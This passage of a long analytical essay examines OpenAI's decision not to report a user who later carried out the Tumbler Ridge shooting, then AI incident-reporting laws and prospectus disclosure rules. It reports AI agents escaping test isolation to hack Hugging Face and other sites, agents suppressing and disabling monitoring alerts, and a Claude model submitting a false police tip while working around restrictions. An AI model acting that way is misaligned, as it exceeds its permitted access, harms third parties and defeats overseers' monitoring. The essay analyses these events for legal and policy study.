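| About a dozen employees debated a referral, and some wanted one | The *Journal*'s reporting on the company's internal discussions | Says the case fell below its threshold |
| Leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police | The complaints and some versions of the *Journal*'s report | Disputes the complaints' account of how it decided |
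| Lehane or a subordinate made the decision, and Altman approved it | Allegation "on information and belief" | Says Lehane was not involved |
| Leaders were protecting the company's image | The plaintiffs' inference from the claims above | Denies that public relations played a part |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, so he was defending a decision by his own staff. His statement is specific enough to check, and a false one would be risky with a lawsuit under way. But he did not say who made the decision, and the company has published no records from the time.

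If the suits survive OpenAI's motions, the plaintiffs can demand the reviewers' notes and the messages that staff and executives exchanged in June 2025. Those records could settle much of the dispute because they may show what the reviewers recommended and who answered them. The chat logs alone will show only what the reviewers could have read.

### Was OpenAI protecting its image or its listing?

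According to Claims Journal, the September suits accuse OpenAI of treating deaths as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand." A company that hoped to list would have had an extra reason to protect its brand, but self-interest alone gave OpenAI good reason to call the RCMP. A referral is private, would probably not have made the news, and required little of the company, while an attack by a user it had failed to report would be a disaster for it.

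The motive makes more sense as a reason for a strict policy. If OpenAI reported thousands of users, people would hear about it, and many might stop confiding in ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, alleges that Lehane was thinking about the political and public relations fallout "if this becomes public." Protecting privacy is also good for business, so it may be hard to tell whether an executive who argued for it was thinking of users' rights or the company's reputation. The *Journal*'s account of the legal team's objections somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that privacy was a real concern, though the lawyers may have had other worries too.

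There is even less evidence that a stock market listing motivated the executives. In late May 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that a planned change in the company's legal structure would make an IPO possible, but did not say that there would be one. The press reported preparations that October, and the company sent the confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026. Executives reviewing the account in June 2025 therefore knew that the company might list someday, but there is no public evidence that they had planned a date for it.

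A listing could more plausibly have influenced what OpenAI did after the shooting. The company had already submitted its draft filing for the listing when it refused to give British Columbia the chat logs and asked the court to seal them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that state attorneys general were also investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users. But a company facing dozens of lawsuits would have reason to resist releasing documents even if it never planned to list.

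### The case against reporting more users

People tell ChatGPT things they might not tell a friend or doctor. They write violent fiction, describe intrusive thoughts they would never act on and rage about people who have hurt them. If they expect OpenAI to call the police, some will stop, including people the chatbot might have persuaded to get help. People seriously planning violence can switch to a service that watches less closely or run a model on their own computer, so more reporting could catch only the careless attackers.

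A mistaken report can also do direct harm. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an advertisement by Edelson PC, the plaintiffs' law firm. The harm can be much worse than distress. In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, while checking on her wellbeing. An officer who comes to see a possible mass shooter will probably be more frightened than one making a routine check, and the person at the door may be in a mental health crisis. In some countries, police may also use a report about a threat as an excuse to search for something else, such as political dissent.

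OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. Under a policy it published in 2025, it does not automatically refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But some suicidal users are also a danger to others. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health, and she killed herself after killing others.

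The number of users makes all of this harder. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Suppose one in ten million of them, or 80 people, is planning a serious attack in a given year. Under a lenient policy, OpenAI would report 90% of the attackers and mistakenly report one in 100,000 other users. Under a strict policy, it would report half of the attackers and mistakenly report one in ten million other users.

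| Policy | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 72 | 8 | about 8,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 40 | 40 | about 80 | 33% |

The lenient policy wrongly reports only 0.001% of harmless users, yet more than 99% of its reports concern people who would not have attacked anyone. Compared with the strict policy, it catches 32 more attackers but sends police to about 7,900 more harmless people, or roughly 250 for each extra attacker.

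Only the number of users in this example is real. If attackers were ten times as common, about 8% of the lenient policy's reports would be correct. The number of attackers is hard to estimate because someone who plans an attack and then gives up may leave no trace outside the chat.

It isn't obvious that 250 mistaken reports are too many. If the police stopped half of the extra attackers, there would be about 500 mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Most people would probably accept 500 awkward doorstep conversations to prevent a school shooting. But if one in every 500 visits ended in a death, the lenient policy would cause about one death for each attack it prevented. That would still be worthwhile if every attack killed eight people, but many kill fewer, and the calculation leaves out the fear and loss of privacy.

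These numbers are a good argument against sending every flagged chat to the police, but a much weaker one against the referral that some employees reportedly wanted in June 2025, because by then software had flagged the account and people had read the conversations. Suppose that investigators look closely at everyone the lenient policy would report, and recommend telling the police about 75% of the attackers and 2% of the others. They would recommend reporting 54 attackers and 160 harmless people. About one recommendation in four would be correct, and few people would want a company to keep quiet about a possible mass shooting at those odds.

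This depends on the investigators being good at their job, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they are. If they can't tell users who are planning violence from users who are fantasizing about it, their recommendation adds little to the software's flag. OpenAI could check by asking police what became of the people it reported, but that wouldn't tell it anything about the people it chose not to report.

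### What US and Canadian law permits

US law allowed OpenAI to tell the authorities in some circumstances. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute, forbids certain online services to disclose the contents of their users' communications. An exception in 18 U.S.C. 2702 lets a provider share them with a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Disclosure under this exception is voluntary. The exception's wording resembles OpenAI's old threshold, and a cautious lawyer might well have modeled the threshold on it.

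The exception does not clearly cover disclosures to the Canadian police, because the statute defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which leaves out the RCMP. A concerned company could report to the FBI, which could alert the RCMP, or rely on another exception, such as the consent of someone who took part in the communication. However, O'Leary's letter attributes the 2025 decision to OpenAI's own threshold and mentions no legal obstacle.

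The statute may not apply to ChatGPT. Congress wrote it for services such as email, which carry messages between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's own product. In her December order, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute covers ChatGPT, or that OpenAI could not itself consent to disclosure. She was ruling on whether to seal court documents, so other courts may disagree. But her finding will make it harder for an AI company to say that the statute prevented it from warning the police.

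In another case, The New York Times obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to the National Law Review, Judge Sidney Stein noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones are tapped. That weakens OpenAI's privacy argument only a little in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the lawyers in the Times case receive chats with the names removed, under a court's protection, and cannot use them to send police to a user's home.

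Canadian law also allowed a warning. In June 2025, PIPEDA, the federal privacy statute for businesses, let a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needed it because of an emergency threatening a person's life, health or security. The company then had to notify the person whose information it had disclosed in writing. A separate provision let a company approach the authorities on its own initiative if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was about to break the law, though neither provision required disclosure.

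### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but there are exceptions for some special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A student had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her without anyone having warned her.

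OpenAI argues that it has no such duty because it is not like a therapist whose patient makes a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person." A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge the threat and sees a few dozen people rather than hundreds of millions. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that OpenAI had people whose job was to assess threats, and that those people had read what this user wrote. Even a therapist's duty generally depends on the patient threatening someone identifiable, so the court may care a great deal about whom Van Rootselaar mentioned in the chats.

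OpenAI has taken the same position in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because staff had discussed the user by June 2025. Altman's apology does not settle the legal question, because a company can regret a decision it was legally free to make.

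If the court finds a duty, it will have to decide what triggers it. A duty that applies only once staff have read a threat would give companies a reason to read fewer chats, much as a company can benefit from not investigating a problem when investors are unsure what it knows. A duty to find threats as well as report them would avoid that problem, but it would require companies to search the private conversations of everyone who uses a chatbot. Congress requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but not to look for it. Such images are usually illegal in themselves, though, whereas a violent conversation may be a crime, fiction or an expression of passing anger.

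Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February 2026, three days after the *Journal*'s report, and left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes," according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly. Two days later, O'Leary promised in the letter to give Canadian police a direct contact and to better detect banned users who return. Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to assess OpenAI's new procedures.

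That month, The Logic reported that the government was already drafting privacy and online harms bills but had not decided whether they would cover chatbots. On the day of the meeting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to include them. Until a legislature or court imposes a duty, each AI company can set its own threshold for reporting users to the police and change it without telling anyone. OpenAI's threshold became a public issue only after the *Journal* reported what OpenAI employees had discussed.

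## Reporting incidents in which an AI model itself causes harm

No statute clearly required OpenAI to report a dangerous user, but three US states and the European Union have passed laws that make AI companies report some of the harm their models cause directly. California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to the police. Neither event clearly met the law's definition of a reportable incident, so the two companies, both of which were preparing to go public, could largely choose when to disclose.

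### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models," which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident," a term that covers four situations:

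1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

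A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

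A fall in share prices does not count toward SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Without that exclusion, an incident that lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 0.1% could pass the threshold. SB 53 leaves the protection of shareholders to other laws.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports.

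Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires the office to combine the information and remove the names, so an investor could not use the yearly report to learn about a particular company.

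New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that lawmakers aligned some key definitions with California's. The part of the incident definition quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) ends with California's wording on materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

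Illinois's SB 315, the third state law that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, also deals with incident reporting and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, a requirement no other state has. An auditor might find an incident that the company had missed or left out of its records.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

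| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | Is the report public? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No, but a yearly anonymized summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but a yearly anonymized summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
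| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

The American fines are too small to deter a trillion-dollar company. In the earlier example, a company gained $0.4 billion by hiding a harm until it had sold 5% of its shares, which is 400 times California's maximum fine for one violation. That fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no stated penalty if they don't. The European fine is more serious, since a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

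### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

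OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says this happened days after the attack, and alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping and misusing other organizations' resources. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. METR, an external evaluator, later investigated.

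The attack took place in July, so OpenAI knew about it for at most about three weeks before telling the public. But it would have gained little by waiting, because Hugging Face already knew and could have announced the attack itself. A company rarely gains from silence when the victim knows what happened, because the chance of exposure is close to 100%.

In another incident, agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters tied OpenAI to it on 4 September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, so the public learned of it from journalists. It is unclear when the company found out, so the four-month gap could reflect poor monitoring, a decision to stay quiet, or both.

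The complaint also alleges, in general terms, that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorized access to databases of widely used code, trusted information websites, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. It further alleges that the agents got administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, outside researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

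OpenAI eventually told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The others may be trivial, such as an agent that reached the internet and did nothing there, or they may include the most embarrassing ones. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the undisclosed incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how the company chose which to disclose.

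### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives.

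Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Its reported explanation is that it did not know about the tip earlier. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it. If so, Anthropic found the tip after 18 September and told the police less than three weeks later.

Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved in its incidents and briefed the White House, which may account for some of those weeks. The company could still have called the police while it investigated the other incidents. Detectives would want to know quickly about a false murder tip, in case someone is acting on it.

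The public learned of the incident on 9 October, when both the police and Anthropic described it. The police were probably first, because CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic still planned to publish a report. In that report, Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. The company attributed most of the behavior it reported to "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot otherwise finish a task, and said it was changing the training to reduce this.

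In late July, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic described three cases in which its models had also broken into other organizations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, published a letter asking whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no others. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after expanding its search to 481 million transcripts.

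| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaks into a third party's system | January 2026 | After its first search missed the case | Anthropic, September |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May 2026 | Unclear | Reuters, 4 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Days later, from Hugging Face | OpenAI, 21 July |
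| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Reportedly after more than two months | Philadelphia police and Anthropic, 9 October |

Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real systems without staff noticing at the time. Anthropic's January break-in went undetected for about eight months, far longer than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found the January break-in by searching its own records, while OpenAI learned of an attack by hundreds of agents only when the victim reported it.

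### Did SB 53 require a report?

The Hugging Face attack involved much of the conduct that worried California's lawmakers. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight. But there are no reports that anyone was hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion, so the attack does not qualify as a loss of control causing injury or as a catastrophic risk that materialized. It would not count as a theft of model weights either, because that category also requires death or injury.

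The provision on deceptive models is harder to apply because it does not require anyone to get hurt. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed their isolation controls. Exploiting a flaw in a barrier is not necessarily deception, though it might be if the model also disguised what it was doing. The exemption for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because the company was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. Whether the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI could point to the limited damage, but a critic could reply that agents able to coordinate an attack of this size might do much worse next time.

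*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack met the reporting threshold. No court has ruled on this, but it would be hard to fine a company for reading the law the same way the state does. Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the German incident either.

A disclosure OpenAI made in early October may come closer. Boone reports that the company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents did so deceptively during ordinary work, and the danger was great enough, OpenAI may have had 15 days to report it. These reports are confidential, so the public wouldn't know whether OpenAI filed one.

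The false tip more clearly falls outside the reporting requirement. Nobody was hurt, the model misled the police rather than Anthropic, and sending a false tip is not among the crimes the law lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so its training may not have used enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model.

If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic might have reported it late. If Anthropic discovered the tip on 19 September, it would have had to report it by 4 October, and it told the police three days after that deadline. If it discovered the tip in the last week of September, it would have been on time, provided that it also told the Office of Emergency Services.

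The date of discovery matters even more in the Hugging Face case. Under California's wording, OpenAI could count the 15 days from the day Hugging Face contacted it, and may well have made its public announcement within that time. The weeks of earlier signs probably would not start the 15-day period if nobody understood them. In New York they might start the 72-hour period, because it can begin once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A manager there who had seen convincing evidence could not wait for a formal finding.

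Under European law, harm to property can make an incident reportable even if no one is injured, and the code of practice specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and it is unclear how far its reporting duty extends to an experimental model that OpenAI was still testing.

All these duties depend on what the company knows, as The Next Web notes, and finding out can hurt the company. If Anthropic had stopped searching after its first 141,000 transcripts, it would have had one fewer break-in to explain. A company that never searched could honestly say it had discovered nothing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan describing how they identify critical safety incidents, but it lets each company decide how thorough the plan should be.

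### Should more incidents be reportable?

SB 53's narrow definition was a concern before the law took effect. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and summed up one result as "no harm, no need to report." Under the reporting provisions, unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it causes death or injury, while the whistleblower provisions have a slightly wider definition that can also include property damage.

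State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had sponsored a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of some incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have been much more likely to qualify under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

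Newsom's spokesperson replied to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs," which is only partly true. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take up that definition without a yearly recommendation.

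In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack whether or not it involved deception or catastrophic risk.

The proposal is probably sincere, but it also benefits OpenAI. A company that voluntarily discloses an incident looks worse than a competitor that keeps a similar incident secret. If every company has to report, OpenAI's disclosures stand out less, and customers and investors can compare the companies more fairly.

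The strongest argument against a wide definition is that it would produce many trivial reports. Agents often try to get around restrictions, and an office that receives thousands of reports could miss a serious one. But the 80 or so incidents at OpenAI are a manageable number, and the state could ask for a few lines about minor incidents and a full account of serious ones. Wider reporting would also let regulators notice when several companies have the same problem.

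### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's safety practices generally. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned about losing control of AI.

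The state did not base its case on a missed SB 53 deadline. It relies on two much older legal tools:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it isolated and closely monitored dangerous models.
- Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

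This choice of claims avoids the question of whether the attack was a critical safety incident. A misleading statement about safety can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if nobody was injured. But the state has to show that OpenAI's promises were misleading, and one failure of the safeguards does not necessarily make a promise to use strong safeguards false. For the nuisance claim, the state has to extend a concept that courts have more often applied to problems such as pollution.

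The state is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution, the profits from any unlawful conduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might matter more to the company than the penalties, whatever their size.

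OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models support the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, and Mission Local mentions that Meta has had one too. This weakens the suggestion that OpenAI was unusually careless, but doesn't answer the charge that it misled people about its own safeguards. Both sides may be partly right about transparency. OpenAI published more about the Hugging Face attack than SB 53 required, but the state says the company answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

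The complaint makes its allegations "based on information and belief," the same cautious phrase the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs used, but some of its evidence is much firmer than theirs. The number of incidents came from OpenAI, and nobody disputes that the attack happened.

Bonta had some power over OpenAI before the attack. In 2025 he cleared the restructuring that made an IPO possible, under an agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start," so the state may have known more than the public did in July, even though OpenAI had no clear duty to file a report under SB 53.

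### Did the coming listings delay disclosure?

Both companies had started the listing process by June 2026, so they made all the disclosure decisions described here with an IPO in view. Neither consistently withheld bad news until it had sold shares. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack about a month after its draft filing became public knowledge. Anthropic disclosed the false tip 17 days before it published its S-1 and 41 days before its shares began trading.

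The listings may still have had some influence. Before selling shares, a company has good reason to disclose anything likely to come out anyway, because investors who buy without knowing about it can sue. A cynical company and a conscientious one might therefore both have published in early October. What Anthropic then told investors about such incidents in its prospectus is a separate question.

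The longest known delays came before the companies found out about the incidents. Anthropic's false tip went unnoticed for more than two months and then took less than three weeks to reach the police. A wish to protect the share price can't explain why a company fails to announce an incident it doesn't know about. It could explain why a company spends too little on looking for incidents, but so could haste to release new models, and the dates can't be used to tell which was the cause.

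OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under its new framework in September, the same month Altman announced that there would be no IPO in 2026. The timing is consistent with the planned listing having discouraged earlier disclosure, but the comparison is rough. The Reuters report and Bonta's investigation also came that month, and either could have made the company more open. OpenAI also still planned to list eventually.

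Competitors' disclosures may have mattered more than timing. OpenAI's announcement in July gave outsiders a reason to ask every AI company whether its test models had broken into someone's servers, which few had reason to ask before. Anthropic published its first three cases within days. This looks like the beginning of the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

The 50 or more incidents that OpenAI had not made public when California sued are the most likely to show whether the listing affected disclosure. A court would want to know when staff discovered each one, how serious they thought it was and who decided not to publish it. If the company held back serious incidents after June 2026 but had promptly disclosed similar ones before, that would be evidence that the IPO influenced its decisions. Messages in which executives discussed the effect on the share sale would be stronger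 evidence.

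## What a prospectus must say about safety incidents

California apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, largely because nobody was hurt. Prospectus rules have no injury threshold. A company that is about to list can often leave out a death, but it must disclose even an incident that hurt nobody if a reasonable investor would care about it.

### Where an incident would appear

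Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must include in their filings, has no item on AI safety. A lawyer deciding whether a prospectus must disclose an incident checks it against three of the general items.

Item 103 requires the company to describe significant lawsuits against it, including any that it knows a government body is planning. It can leave out a suit that is mainly about damages if the sum at stake is no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If all of that counts as current assets, the company could omit a suit for $13 billion, although it must add together suits that raise the same issues. The threshold is much lower for environmental cases to which a government is a party.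 The company generally has to disclose these once the possible fine reaches $300,000, or a higher figure that it chooses, up to $1 million.

Item 303 requires management's discussion of the business to include known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results. Managers first ask whether a known danger is reasonably likely to happen. If it isn't, they can leave it out. If they can't tell, they must assume it will happen and discuss it, unless a material effect is still not reasonably likely. A break-in by a company's agents would belong in this discussion if, for example, large customers were threatening to cancel their contracts because of it.

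Most incidents disclosed in a prospectus appear under Item 105, which requires a discussion of the material factors that make the shares "speculative or risky." The item discourages generic warnings that any company could give. If the risk factors exceed 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

The lawyer then rereads the rest of the document, because another SEC rule requires the company to include any other material information readers need to avoid being misled. If the company describes how carefully it isolates dangerous models, it may also have to disclose that one escaped.

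### When is an incident material?

The Supreme Court gave the standard definition of materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied holding merger talks, the Court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

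Suppose that agents made by the $800 billion company in the earlier example break into another firm's network. Nobody is hurt, and repairs and a settlement will cost $50 million. The company's lawyers think there is a small chance of something much worse:

| What follows the break-in | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and a settlement only | 90% | $0.05 billion | $0.045 billion |
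| Some large customers leave | 8% | $10 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Regulators stop the company selling agents for a year | 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The expected loss is about $2.85 billion, or 0.36% of the company's value. An investor putting in $10,000 would expect to lose $36.

No statute or court sets a minimum percentage. In 1999 SEC staff warned companies not to treat 5%, a common rule of thumb for accounting errors, as a cutoff. The company's lawyers could argue that shares often move by more than 0.36% in a morning. A buyer could reply that a 2% chance of losing an eighth of the investment is worth knowing about, and that mining companies lost a similar share of their value when they disclosed imminent danger orders. I expect a careful lawyer would put the break-in among the risk factors. The company could still leave it out of management's discussion, since a 2% danger is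 probably not "reasonably likely" and Item 303 doesn't use the test from *Basic*.

Most of the expected loss comes from a ban, the least likely outcome and the one the lawyers know least about. If they put the chance of a ban at 4%, the expected loss rises to about $4.8 billion. A company that wants to leave the incident out of its prospectus can easily choose a low probability in good faith.

A death can fail the same test. If a company worth $800 billion settles with a family for $20 million after a chatbot user's suicide, the payment is 0.0025% of the company's value. At a startup worth $400 million, it would be 5%. The larger a company grows, the more people its products can hurt before any one case becomes material. The lawyer's answer changes if the death is one of many, or if it exposes a fault in the main product.

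### Suing over what a prospectus leaves out

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of shares sue if the registration statement, on the day it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that SEC rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares. Everyone except the company can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the misstatement or omission made the shares fall.

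Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. If news of an improperly omitted incident took the price from $83 to $73, the buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion under Section 11, while California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million. Section 11 covers only losses below the offering price, so someone who paid $97 at the end of the first day could not recover the first $14 of a fall.

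Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Anyone who bought directly from the banks can show this, but people who bought on the exchange may not be able to. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their existing shares from the first day of trading, and those shares look identical to shares from the offering in a brokerage account.

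Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, applies to any purchase or sale of shares, including those made years after a listing. Investors who sue under it must prove that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly, that they relied on what it told the market and that the deception caused their loss.

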